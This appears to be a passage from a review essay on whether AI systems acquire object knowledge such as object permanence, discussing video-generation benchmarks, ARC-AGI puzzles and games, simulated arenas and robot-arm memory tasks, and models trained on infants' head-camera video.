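| Obstruction | 20 | A ball reaches a barrier with a hole that is too small |
| Falling | 21 | A trapdoor opens under a ball |
| Collision | 19 | A ball hits a rack of other balls |

Each program supplied 10,000 training clips and two exam questions, for a total of 1.5 million clips and 300 questions. A standard clip lasts five seconds. The generator receives the first half and a written prompt, and must produce the second half, which contains the key event.

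One container item works like this:

1. Two boxes with different marks stand open, with a different object in each.
2. The boxes close and begin to change places. The first half of the clip ends after they have crossed.
3. The generator has to finish the exchange and open the boxes.
4. In the correct video, each object is still in the box with its original mark, so the objects have changed sides too.

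A generator that tracked only which object was on the left would put both objects in the wrong boxes. One that kept no information about the objects might show empty boxes or invent new contents. The item therefore tests the "somewhere in particular" part of object permanence. Seedance 2.5 made a similar mistake with the cups on the turntable. It turned the cups correctly, but then revealed the ball under the cup that was now at the front, although the ball's cup had moved to the back.

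The team used the 1.5 million clips to train PWM-WROP, a 16-billion-parameter model based on Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano. They compared it with 13 other systems of three types. Continuation models add frames to the end of the clip. Reference models use the clip as a guide and generate the whole event again. Editing models repaint the clip frame by frame, which makes it hard for them to show anything that happens later.

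Twenty people compared pairs of videos without knowing which systems had made them. Each choice took account of three things at once: whether the video matched the prompt, whether the motion looked natural, and whether objects persisted and stayed solid. The team turned 361 such comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These are eight of the 14:

| System | Type | Elo rating | 95 per cent interval |
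|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Reference | 1723.6 | 1629–1865 |
| MiniMax H3 | Reference | 1723.6 | 1645–1838 |
| PWM-WROP | Continuation | 1679.5 | 1604–1782 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Reference | 1649.6 | 1554–1752 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Editing | 1518.3 | 1425–1622 |
| Grok Imagine | Continuation | 1457.0 | 1363–1555 |
| LTX-2.3 Extend | Continuation | 1453.4 | 1364–1546 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continuation | 1248.0 | 1137–1316 |

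PWM-WROP came first among the four continuation models and third overall, behind two commercial systems, even though its videos had a much lower resolution. The intervals for the top four overlap heavily, so their order is uncertain, but PWM-WROP's lead over the other continuation models is much clearer. MAGI-1 came last, although it did well on Physics-IQ when given three seconds of video, so the two tests don't measure the same thing.

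### What the ranking can show

On the usual Elo scale, the chance that raters prefer system A to system B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

PWM-WROP's ratings imply that raters would prefer its video to Grok Imagine's about 78 per cent of the time, and to Wan 3.0 Prime's about 44 per cent. But the ratings don't measure how often each model's videos are right.

Suppose that raters care only about physics, and choose at random when both videos are right or both are wrong. If A is right in a fraction a of cases and B in a fraction b, independently, the chance that they prefer A is

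a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2.

Raters' preferences depend only on the difference between how often the two systems are right. They will prefer A in 60 per cent of comparisons whether A is right 90 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, or A 30 per cent and B 10 per cent. A system could therefore top the ranking and still get most of the physics wrong. In the scene with a hole too small for the ball, both top-rated systems showed the ball passing through.

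PWM-WROP was also the only system trained on an earlier set of clips made by the same 150 programs that produced the exam. The exam clips were new variations, but the model had already seen thousands of versions of each scene, with the same kinds of camera view and hand-animated motion. Kang and colleagues' generators also performed perfectly within their training range. PWM-WROP may have learned that hidden objects persist, or only how 150 animated scenes usually end. Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2 on drawn boxes, which leaves the same question open.

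It is unclear how much the training helped, because the untrained Cosmos3-Nano wasn't among the 14 systems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in design could explain part of PWM-WROP's lead. A larger model in the same family, Cosmos3 Super, scored 1409.2, but it ran as an editing model.

Results varied by family. PWM-WROP ranked first for screens that cover still objects and third for both moving objects and containers. It ranked only fifth for obstruction and eighth for collisions, even though its training had included 190,000 collision clips. These ranks are rough, however, because each system took part in only about five or six comparisons in each of the three solidity families.

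WROP is therefore promising but limited evidence that training data can supply object knowledge without any change to a generator's architecture. A stronger test would leave some of the 150 programs out of training, then compare the model with Cosmos3-Nano on scenes from those programs, counting how often each object ends up in the right place. Real footage would be an even harder test. Cosmos3-N, apparently the same base model, scored 29.1 on the corrected Physics-IQ in tests by Rädsch and colleagues, so researchers could run PWM-WROP on the same videos and compare the results.

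## What happens when a system must act on objects?

An agent that has to fetch a hidden ball must decide where to go without being able to check the ball's location. The best-known recent tests of acting agents are the ARC-AGI-3 games, on which the top score rose from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to 100 per cent in November. The games' designers assumed that players understand objects, and weren't mainly testing whether they remember hidden ones. Some less prominent tests, in simulated rooms and on simulated robot arms, do test this memory.

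### From puzzles to games

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape drops until it lands on another one. To find that rule, a solver has to treat a patch of blue cells as a single object, but doesn't need any words or facts.

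In March 2025, Chollet's non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules, often with several steps. People need about 30 seconds on average for an older puzzle and 300 seconds for a newer one, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

AI systems took years to make progress on ARC-AGI-1 but nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 in less than two years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and colleagues report that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and in December of that year ARC Prize listed 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

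Small systems have improved too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. So a fair share of these puzzles require neither an enormous model nor one that has read much of the web. (A solver without any neural network, which Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, guided with hand-coded detectors for core knowledge, scored 13.33 per cent on a different set.)

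Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC-AGI stores its grids as whole numbers, with its own convention for which number stands for which colour. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", both correct under that convention. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

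That doesn't mean the model had seen the test puzzles, which are private. But a laboratory could repeatedly have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few test items would be really new to the model. On Chollet's definition, this practice counts as experience and makes a high score less impressive. It also makes the score weaker evidence of general object knowledge. The puzzles are supposed to presuppose that knowledge, but a model that has practised on a million grids could have learned about objects from the grids, in a form that works nowhere else.

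### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to find out by trying things, and then apply what it has learned to a series of harder levels. Nothing changes between moves, so the player can think for as long as it likes.

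The designers limit the games to what they call core knowledge:

- **Objectness:** things are coherent and persistent, and can move, collide or go behind one another.
- **Geometry and topology:** symmetry, rotation, holes, inside and outside.
- **Basic physics:** gravity, momentum and bouncing.
- **Agentness:** some objects pursue goals.

They exclude letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". This list is broader than core knowledge in Spelke's sense because it includes gravity and momentum.

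In one game, the player rotates a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Another is a maze where some of the guards patrol. The games are meant to be easy for people. In testing, the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses. For each completed level,

level score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the agent needs)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. The "person" is roughly the middle-ranked member of the public among those who completed the level on their first try. If that person needed 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25 per cent for the level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number, so any level it completes there is worth at least 4 per cent.

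Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. An agent that completes all five but always takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent. A middling score can mean that an agent failed to understand the later levels, or that it understood every level but did so slowly.

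An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. The designers made that level so easy that even random play occasionally completes it. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.5 per cent, so it must have failed most of the first levels or used far more moves than a person would.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a human score of 100 per cent. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers kept the games that at least two of them completed. The score therefore means that every game is solvable by ordinary people, but a typical person wouldn't solve them all.

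### From 0.5 to 100 per cent

These are some of the scores, in per cent, on the semi-private set of 55 games that the public can't see. ARC Prize doesn't name the setup for Fable 5.2 on its results page, but 97.7 is well above the model's standard score, so it presumably comes from the adapted setup.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
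| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 or 81 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

(Reports differ on Fable 5.2's standard score. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives 79 per cent in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", while Faisal gives 81.2.)

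The two setups differ in what a model can keep from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes down. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5 per cent on the standard setup and 98.0 per cent on the adapted one. Higher effort raised the standard score to 62.7 per cent but barely changed the adapted score. The model could evidently work out the games, and much of its trouble on the standard setup came from losing its earlier work.

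In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* made part of the case for the adapted setup, reporting that two settings of this kind had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that setups built for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings open to every customer are fair. His distinction seems right for a test of what a system can do, though the standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

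Skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Success at the games also doesn't require one of the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that used a compressed open model, running on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tried short batches of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and scripts it could reuse. It reached 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, with no training on the test games.

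### Did the models lack object knowledge when they failed?

Replays of failed games suggest that models did not acquire object knowledge between March and November. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored below half a per cent.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did to an object without working out what the action was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped or poured paint, but it never combined these into a plan to turn the container and then dip it. In a game with two characters and two outlines to fill, GPT-5.5 correctly identified all four but didn't commit to that interpretation.

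Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Breakout or Pong, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Sometimes they won a level by luck. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the two-character game in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported the active character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

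These models could pick out objects on the grid and described them as turning, moving and filling spaces. But they didn't work out how this game worked, and they didn't test their ideas about it carefully. So their low scores weren't good evidence that they lacked object knowledge, and the later high scores aren't good evidence that newer models have gained it. Newer models probably improved mostly at exploring, testing ideas and remembering the results.

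GPT-6 Astra's notes do show that it used object concepts. It wrote down where things were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. With the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For the maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to model the patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened.

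Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he feels vindicated that an OpenAI product now builds and manipulates such models, and he welcomes it, but he adds that nobody outside the company knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. The notes support his view that representing separate objects and explicit rules is useful, but not his further view that designers should build the representations in, because a model could have learned to take notes this way from its training data, which includes a great deal of computer code.

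A stronger case for giving models some structure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software, Schema, makes a model go through a fixed procedure:

1. Decide which parts of the grid are objects, and which of their properties to track.
2. Write the rules for how these change as an executable program.
3. Check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far.
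4. Use the program to plan, and revise it when a prediction fails.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games without Schema and 95.35 per cent with it, with no change to the model's parameters. However, the public games are easier than the private ones, and Zeng and colleagues used a stronger setting to replay the games that went badly, then kept the better score. Schema also combines the instruction to look for objects with testing and planning, so the gain can't be credited to any one of these. Within two months, GPT-6 Astra did even better on the harder games using only general-purpose features, which fits Sutton's argument that general methods tend to overtake those built on human knowledge.

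### Clean grids and hidden things

The designers intended the games to test reasoning, so they largely removed the need for perception. A model receives each frame as text rather than as an image, and every cell has exactly one of 16 values. There are no shadows or reflections, and a red object doesn't look brown in poor light.

The game provides no list of objects, so the model still has to decide which cells belong together. This is a simple version of the problem of picking objects out of a scene, which Spelke considers basic. On a grid, a short program can often solve it by grouping neighbouring cells of the same colour that move together. Picking objects out of a photograph is much harder. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the ARC-AGI-3 games in September, but in October it still did far worse than people on Guo and colleagues' questions about photographs and videos.

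Hidden objects may well occur in the games. The designers' definition of objectness includes objects that go out of sight, and ARC Prize encouraged game mechanics with hidden state in an early call for ideas on its *ARC-AGI-3* page for the 2025 preview. A model that scores 100 per cent must have handled any such cases in the 55 games. But ARC Prize doesn't report separate scores for games that hide something, so we can't tell from the scores how many cases there were or how hard they were.

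An agent that takes notes could also solve such a game differently from an infant. It can write "key under the left block" and read the note a hundred moves later. Software by Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the 2026 competition's prize for the best paper, gives the model a complete history of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. An agent with that history doesn't need to keep a hidden object in mind, since it can look up the last frame that showed it.

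An agent sometimes needs more than the last frame in which it saw an object. In Xie and Alanwar's example of a hand that closes over a coin, a note of the coin's position becomes wrong as soon as the hand moves. The agent has to know that the coin moves with the hand and correct the note. If it does this reliably, it has object permanence, even though its representation of the coin is a line of text. But the note helps only if the agent saw the coin and understood what the hand did, which is easy on a grid and hard in a video.

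ARC Prize warns against reading too much into the result. It describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The score also doesn't reflect cost or thinking time. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. A robot reaching for a cup that is about to fall also has less time to think than GPT-6 Astra has in these games.

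### Hidden food in a simulated room

Animal-AI resembles the infant and animal experiments more closely. It is a simulated three-dimensional arena where researchers can give AI agents tasks based on animal studies. The agent sees the arena from inside, as an animal would, and has to reach a ball that stands for food. In the object-permanence tasks, the food goes out of sight before the agent can reach it, so the agent can't succeed by heading for whatever is visible.

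*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris et al., 2024) used the arena to test two programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. One, DreamerV3, also learns a world model and practises inside it. The study compared both programs with children, agents that moved at random and agents that followed simple hand-written rules. All did three kinds of object-permanence task and a range of control tasks.

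The controls are essential because an agent can miss hidden food by steering badly and can find it by wandering around. The children did well on all the tasks. The learning programs had mixed results, and their pattern of successes and failures across the two kinds of task gave no sign of robust object permanence. DreamerV3's result shows that a program with a world model can learn to predict what its actions will lead to, well enough to earn rewards, and still not keep track of things it can't see.

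Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) put language models in the same arena in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. The models received images and controlled the agent without any extra training. They could complete some of the tasks, which included following objects that went out of sight, but children did better. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024, long before any model could play the ARC-AGI-3 games. The method is still good for the current question, because it combines seeing, remembering and acting, and children can be given the same tasks.

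### Robot arms and shell games

A robot's control program, or policy, often chooses each movement from only the latest camera image or a short run of images. That is enough to pick up a visible cup, but not to find a ball hidden under one of several identical cups, as in a shell game. Once the ball is covered, the image looks the same whichever cup the ball is under, so a policy with no memory can only guess.

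MIKASA-Robo (Cherepanov et al., 2025) is a set of 32 tasks for a simulated robot arm, all of which require memory. Some are shell games, in which the arm sees a ball before mugs cover it and must then touch, push or pick up the right mug. In other tasks, the arm has to remember a colour or a shape after the object has gone. Not all of the tasks test object permanence, because an arm can pick the red cube by remembering that it saw a red cube earlier, without representing the first cube as still existing.

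Even for the shell game, the success rate mixes memory with skill at moving the arm. A comparison with transparent mugs would separate them. Let v be the success rate when the ball stays visible and h the rate when it is hidden. Suppose that the arm remembers the right place in a fraction m of the hidden trials and otherwise picks one of k mugs at random. Then

h = v × [m + (1 − m)/k],

and so

m = (h/v − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

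If the arm succeeds in 90 per cent of trials with transparent mugs and 60 per cent with opaque ones, and there are three mugs, then h/v is 0.67 and m is 0.5, which means the arm remembers the ball half the time. Another arm might succeed in only 50 per cent of trials with transparent mugs and 45 per cent with opaque ones. Its m is 0.85, so it has a better memory than the first arm despite its lower score.

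The most prominent robot results of late 2026 can't be used for this calculation. "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", published in November by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is remarkable for a model not designed to control robots, and it shows that such models can deal with objects outside a grid. But the total combines all ten tasks and doesn't measure memory for hidden objects. An episode could equally fail because of poor balance, a bad grip or a misjudged distance.

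In the same month, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success. This is good evidence that a robot can handle familiar parts in a familiar place. A part may disappear from view when it goes into a container, but a robot can often look again, and a production line is arranged so that the next part is where the robot expects it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the robot would search in the right container if someone moved a part while the robot watched and then closed the lid.

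## Can object knowledge be learned from a child's amount of experience?

Most of the systems discussed so far learned from far more video or text than any child takes in. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, put V-JEPA 2's training set at over 1.73 million hours of video. A young child, awake for about ten hours a day, would need more than 470 years to see that much. By five months, babies have been awake for about 1,500 hours, and in the laboratory they already look longer at some impossible events.

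A model that learns about objects from the whole internet doesn't show whether a child's amount of experience would be enough, because enough examples can make up for weak priors. A model that started with no assumptions about objects and learned from 1,500 hours of experience or less would be much better evidence that object priors are unnecessary. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might need object priors, or it might only need a better general learning method or some kind of experience that a camera doesn't record.

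### What a head camera records

In *SAYCam*, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) released recordings from three children who wore a head camera for about two hours a week, starting at six to eight months old and stopping at 24 to 31 months. The version used in the experiments below has 472 hours of recordings. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) released 868 hours from 31 families, recorded when the children were between five months and three years old. The picture is sharper and taller than SAYCam's, so it shows what the child's hands are doing, and the camera also records head movements. The BabyView project has since released 1,428 hours and is aiming for 4,000, which it counts as one year of a child's life.

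Sullivan and colleagues say a child's visual experience up to age two and a half is about a hundred times larger than the SAYCam video collection. At ten waking hours a day, that experience comes to roughly 9,000 hours, which is closer to 20 times the whole collection, or 50 to 70 times the footage from each child.

The children's ages are a bigger problem than the number of hours recorded. The infants in the experiments with screens and falling balls were mostly three and a half to five and a half months old, and these recordings begin at about the top of that range. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) mentions an earlier set of head-camera recordings in which infants' views shifted from faces to hands as they grew. So a model trained on SAYCam or BabyView gets roughly the right amount of video, but from children older than most of those infants, and the video probably shows more handling of objects than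 a three-month-old sees.

### Recognising things from a child's view

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained standard image networks separately on each SAYCam child's video, without labels. They then used labelled pictures to train a simple readout for each of nine tests, such as naming objects and marking them in a picture. On average, the networks did 65 to 70 per cent as well as one trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. An untrained network did 19 per cent as well.

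The networks were worse than the ImageNet network at separating objects from their surroundings. They responded more to the background and did worse when a familiar object appeared in a new setting. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network has to see objects against many different backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background, and one child's home doesn't offer many. Photographs also help a network in a way that head-camera video doesn't, because the photographer has often already picked out an object and centered it in the frame.

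Orhan and Lake conclude that an inborn ability to segment objects "may be unnecessary", but leave open whether a network without one could reach a human level. Long and colleagues sound much more pessimistic. They trained a newer network on BabyView and SAYCam, and extrapolated that it would need more than 10 million hours of such video, or about 2,700 years of waking life, to match people on ImageNet.

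The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. On one of Long and colleagues' measures, a network trained on SAYCam named 52.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 77.6 per cent for one trained on ImageNet itself. The first score is 68 per cent of the second, in line with Orhan and Lake's average. The 2,700-year figure is an estimate of how much more video would close the remaining gap, given that doubling the BabyView hours had raised accuracy by at most one point. Long and colleagues point out that toddlers couldn't name all thousand ImageNet categories either. Naming a breed of dog also requires very different knowledge from expecting a ball to stay behind a screen.

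### Predicting the next frame, then nudging it

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, changed both what the network learns to predict and how to get answers out of it. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) has no slots for objects and uses no labels. "Zero-shot" means that it gets no training or examples for the tasks in the tests. Each training step works like this:

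1. The program takes two frames of a video, 0.15 to 0.45 seconds apart, and cuts each into 1,024 small patches.
2. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10 per cent of the patches from the second.
3. It predicts the pixels in the rest of the second frame.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error, ‖real second frame − predicted second frame‖².

Suppose a child pushes a red mug across a table. The network has to get the mug's appearance from the first frame, because a few scattered patches from the second frame can't show what the mug looks like. It has to infer the motion from those patches, because the first frame can't show where the mug is going. The task therefore pushes the network to separate appearance from motion. Very few patches are enough to show the motion. On 100 test clips, revealing ten patches cut the prediction error by 65 per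 cent, and revealing about a hundred cut it by 90 per cent.

Because a few patches control the motion, researchers can change them and see what follows. To find the outline of the mug:

1. They give the network a still picture as the first frame.
2. As the second frame, they show it one patch of the mug, moved by about 30 pixels, and the corners of the picture, unmoved. The corners indicate that the camera is still.
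3. The network fills in everything else. If it has learned that mugs hold together, the whole mug moves and the table doesn't.
4. A program marks whatever moved.
5. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

The researchers estimate depth in a similar way. They add a white dot to the left-eye picture of a scene and see where the network puts it in the right-eye picture, since nearer points shift further between the two.

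### What ZWM learned from children's video

Aw and colleagues trained two sizes of ZWM on the 868 hours of BabyView. The smaller network correctly picked the further of two points 94.2 per cent of the time and the larger one 89.3 per cent, a difference of only about five pairs, since the main set has 103. GPT-4o scored 65 per cent and people 84.5 per cent, but the people saw a single picture, whereas ZWM had the views from both eyes. A model that other researchers had trained on two-eyed views labelled with the correct answers got every pair right.

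For outlines, the score is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the area covered by either.

| Model | Training | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ZWM, smaller and larger | BabyView | 0.50, 0.50 |
| ZWM, smaller and larger | 7,000 hours of mixed video | 0.52, 0.61 |
| DINOv3 | BabyView | 0.48 |
| Mask2Former, best version | Outlines drawn by people | 0.51 |
| SAM 2 | Outlines drawn by people | 0.62 |

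ZWM roughly matches one well-known system that learned from hand-drawn outlines. But DINOv3 comes close after training on the same children's video. It learns from still images by giving similar features to different views of the same picture, and it reached 0.52 with sharper input pictures. Quite different learners can therefore get much of the information needed to outline objects.

The test of physical events used 100 pairs of photographs of a hand moving things on a table. The pairs showed an object moving as a whole, one object supporting another, or one object either pushing a second or not. ZWM received the "before" picture and a patch showing where the hand ended up, and had to predict the "after" picture. Aw and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real "after" picture than to the "before" picture. Both sizes of ZWM got about 95 per cent right.

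That is an easy standard, because a rough prediction can still be closer to the outcome than to no change. So Aw and colleagues also measured how much of the change each prediction captured, on a scale from 0 (nothing moves) to 1 (exactly what happened). For the object the hand moved, the larger network scored 0.93 on events where an object held together, but 0.74 and 0.79 on the two kinds of support.

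A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from one child, aged nine to 30 months, did about as well on most tasks. Versions that went through that child's clips only once, roughly in order of age, did too. A network with no object slots could therefore learn from one child's recordings, equal to about 13 waking days, that the parts of a thing usually move together and that a pushed object can push another. These are close to cohesion and contact, two of the five expectations about objects.

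The order in which ZWM's abilities appeared also bears on Spelke's argument that a learner who can't pick out objects can't learn about them. ZWM made 80 per cent of its eventual improvement on physical events in the first 9 per cent of its training, but needed about 70 per cent of its training to reach the same point in outlining objects. Aw and colleagues warn that such timings depend partly on how hard each test is. Even so, the network was predicting how objects would move long before it could outline them accurately.

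### What the test leaves out

Aw and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't test object permanence. They considered scenes with hidden objects but decided that these mainly test working memory, so a failure wouldn't show whether a model understood how objects move. Leaving such scenes out is sensible for a test of motion, but a test of permanence has to include memory.

ZWM couldn't currently pass such a test, because it works with only two frames. It is good at detecting that a point visible in one frame has gone out of sight in the next, but it can't store the point's location. Aw and colleagues describe training on more frames, with a longer memory, as an important next step.

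### Children's video and impossible events

Su and colleagues tested models on hidden objects using IntPhys 2. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, and it scored 50 per cent, which is chance. A pixel-predicting model trained on SAYCam scored 53 per cent, a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of internet tutorials scored 54, and V-JEPA 2 scored 52. The researchers conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough, and suggest that a learner also needs information about its own movements.

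The results don't support a claim that strong. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 3,600 times as much video as SAYCam contains, and it also performed at chance. A test that every model fails can't show whether children's video is better or worse than other video. Su and colleagues also didn't train any model with information about movement, so the suggestion about movement remains untested.

The SAYCam model may also have had too little training. According to *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, its saved file records about 467,000 two-second clips, or 260 hours of viewing. That is less than one pass through SAYCam, and V-JEPA 2 processed nearly 870 times as many clips. The V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials, by contrast, went through its videos many times. Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA on BabyView for longer, about 1,500 hours of viewing, but it still scored near 50 per cent on the videos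 made to test PLATO.

### Objective, task or data?

Aw and colleagues also trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView and gave it the test with the hand, which makes some direct comparisons possible. These are the percentages correct:

| Model and training video | Hand moving objects | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ZWM, BabyView | 94–95 | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2, BabyView | 37 | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2, internet video | 96 | 52 |
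| V-JEPA, SAYCam | not tested | 50 |

(The two scores for internet-trained V-JEPA 2 come from different sizes of the model.)

Both the task and the training data matter. V-JEPA 2 trained on internet video does very well on short events in plain view, but no better than guessing on IntPhys 2. On the hand test, it scored 96 per cent, while a model of the same size trained on children's video scored 37 per cent. A score below 50 means that the model's predictions were usually closer to the starting picture, as if nothing had moved. The model trained on children's video had still learned useful visual features, since a simple classifier could use them to name 53 per cent of ImageNet pictures.

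When trained on the same 868 hours of video, ZWM scored about 95 and V-JEPA 2 scored 37, which suggests that the training objective explains the gap. V-JEPA can often fill in a hidden block from the visible blocks around it, whereas ZWM cannot do its task without the earlier frame. However, Aw and colleagues had to score V-JEPA 2 on features and ZWM on pixels, and they trained V-JEPA 2 with its default settings, which its designers had chosen for training on far more video.

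Aw and colleagues compared the two models by how well their features predicted recorded brain activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques looking at pictures. Replacing the usual training data with BabyView lowered the best result by 10.4 per cent for V-JEPA 2, but by only about 2 per cent for ZWM. The switch also removed more of V-JEPA 2's data, since it usually trains on over a million hours of video and ZWM on 7,000, but the result fits the view that ZWM's objective works better with a child's video.

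Aw and colleagues also separated the effect of the training objective from the effect of the method used to extract answers. They trained another network that received only 10 per cent of *both* frames, and they extracted answers from each network in two ways, by changing the input and comparing the predictions, and by matching similar features.

| The network sees | Method | Depth, % correct | Outline overlap |
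|---|---|---|---|
| All of frame one, 10% of frame two | Change and compare | 94.2 | 0.50 |
| All of frame one, 10% of frame two | Match features | 87.2 | 0.42 |
| 10% of both frames | Change and compare | 71.8 | 0.48 |
| 10% of both frames | Match features | 69.5 | 0.38 |

Depth estimates depend mostly on the training objective. Object outlines depend more on how the network is queried, and they change little when appearance and motion are no longer kept separate. They did get much worse, however, falling to 0.21, in a network that saw 55 per cent of both frames. So ZWM's ability to find objects comes in good part from the procedure of nudging a patch and marking what moves, which people designed.

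None of these studies tested ZWM's objective on hidden objects. The obvious experiment is to give ZWM a memory of several seconds, train it on BabyView, and run Xie and Alanwar's test of whether the prediction for a covered region still contains the ball.

### Newborn chicks and copies of their cages

Chicks allow a closer comparison because researchers can control everything the birds see. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) used results from chicks that hatched in darkness and then spent a week with a single object, which rotated through 60 degrees on a screen. Afterwards, the chicks could tell this object from an unfamiliar one, even across 11 new viewpoint ranges.

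The team built a copy of the cage in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, and recorded 80,000 images, or a little over two hours at ten images a second. They trained transformers (general-purpose networks that, unlike convolutional ones, don't assume any spatial structure) to give similar features to images seen within 0.3 seconds of each other. If s_k is the similarity between the current image and image k, divided by a constant, the quantity to reduce is

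−log [(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) / Σ e^(s_k)],

where images 1 and 2 are the next two and the sum covers all the other images in the batch. The network does well when the next two images resemble the current one more than the rest do.

The networks matched or beat the chicks. An earlier comparison had found the same for convolutional networks, so this kind of learning works with or without convolution. But the networks had an advantage during testing. To read out their answers, the team trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, then tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one object, from one range.

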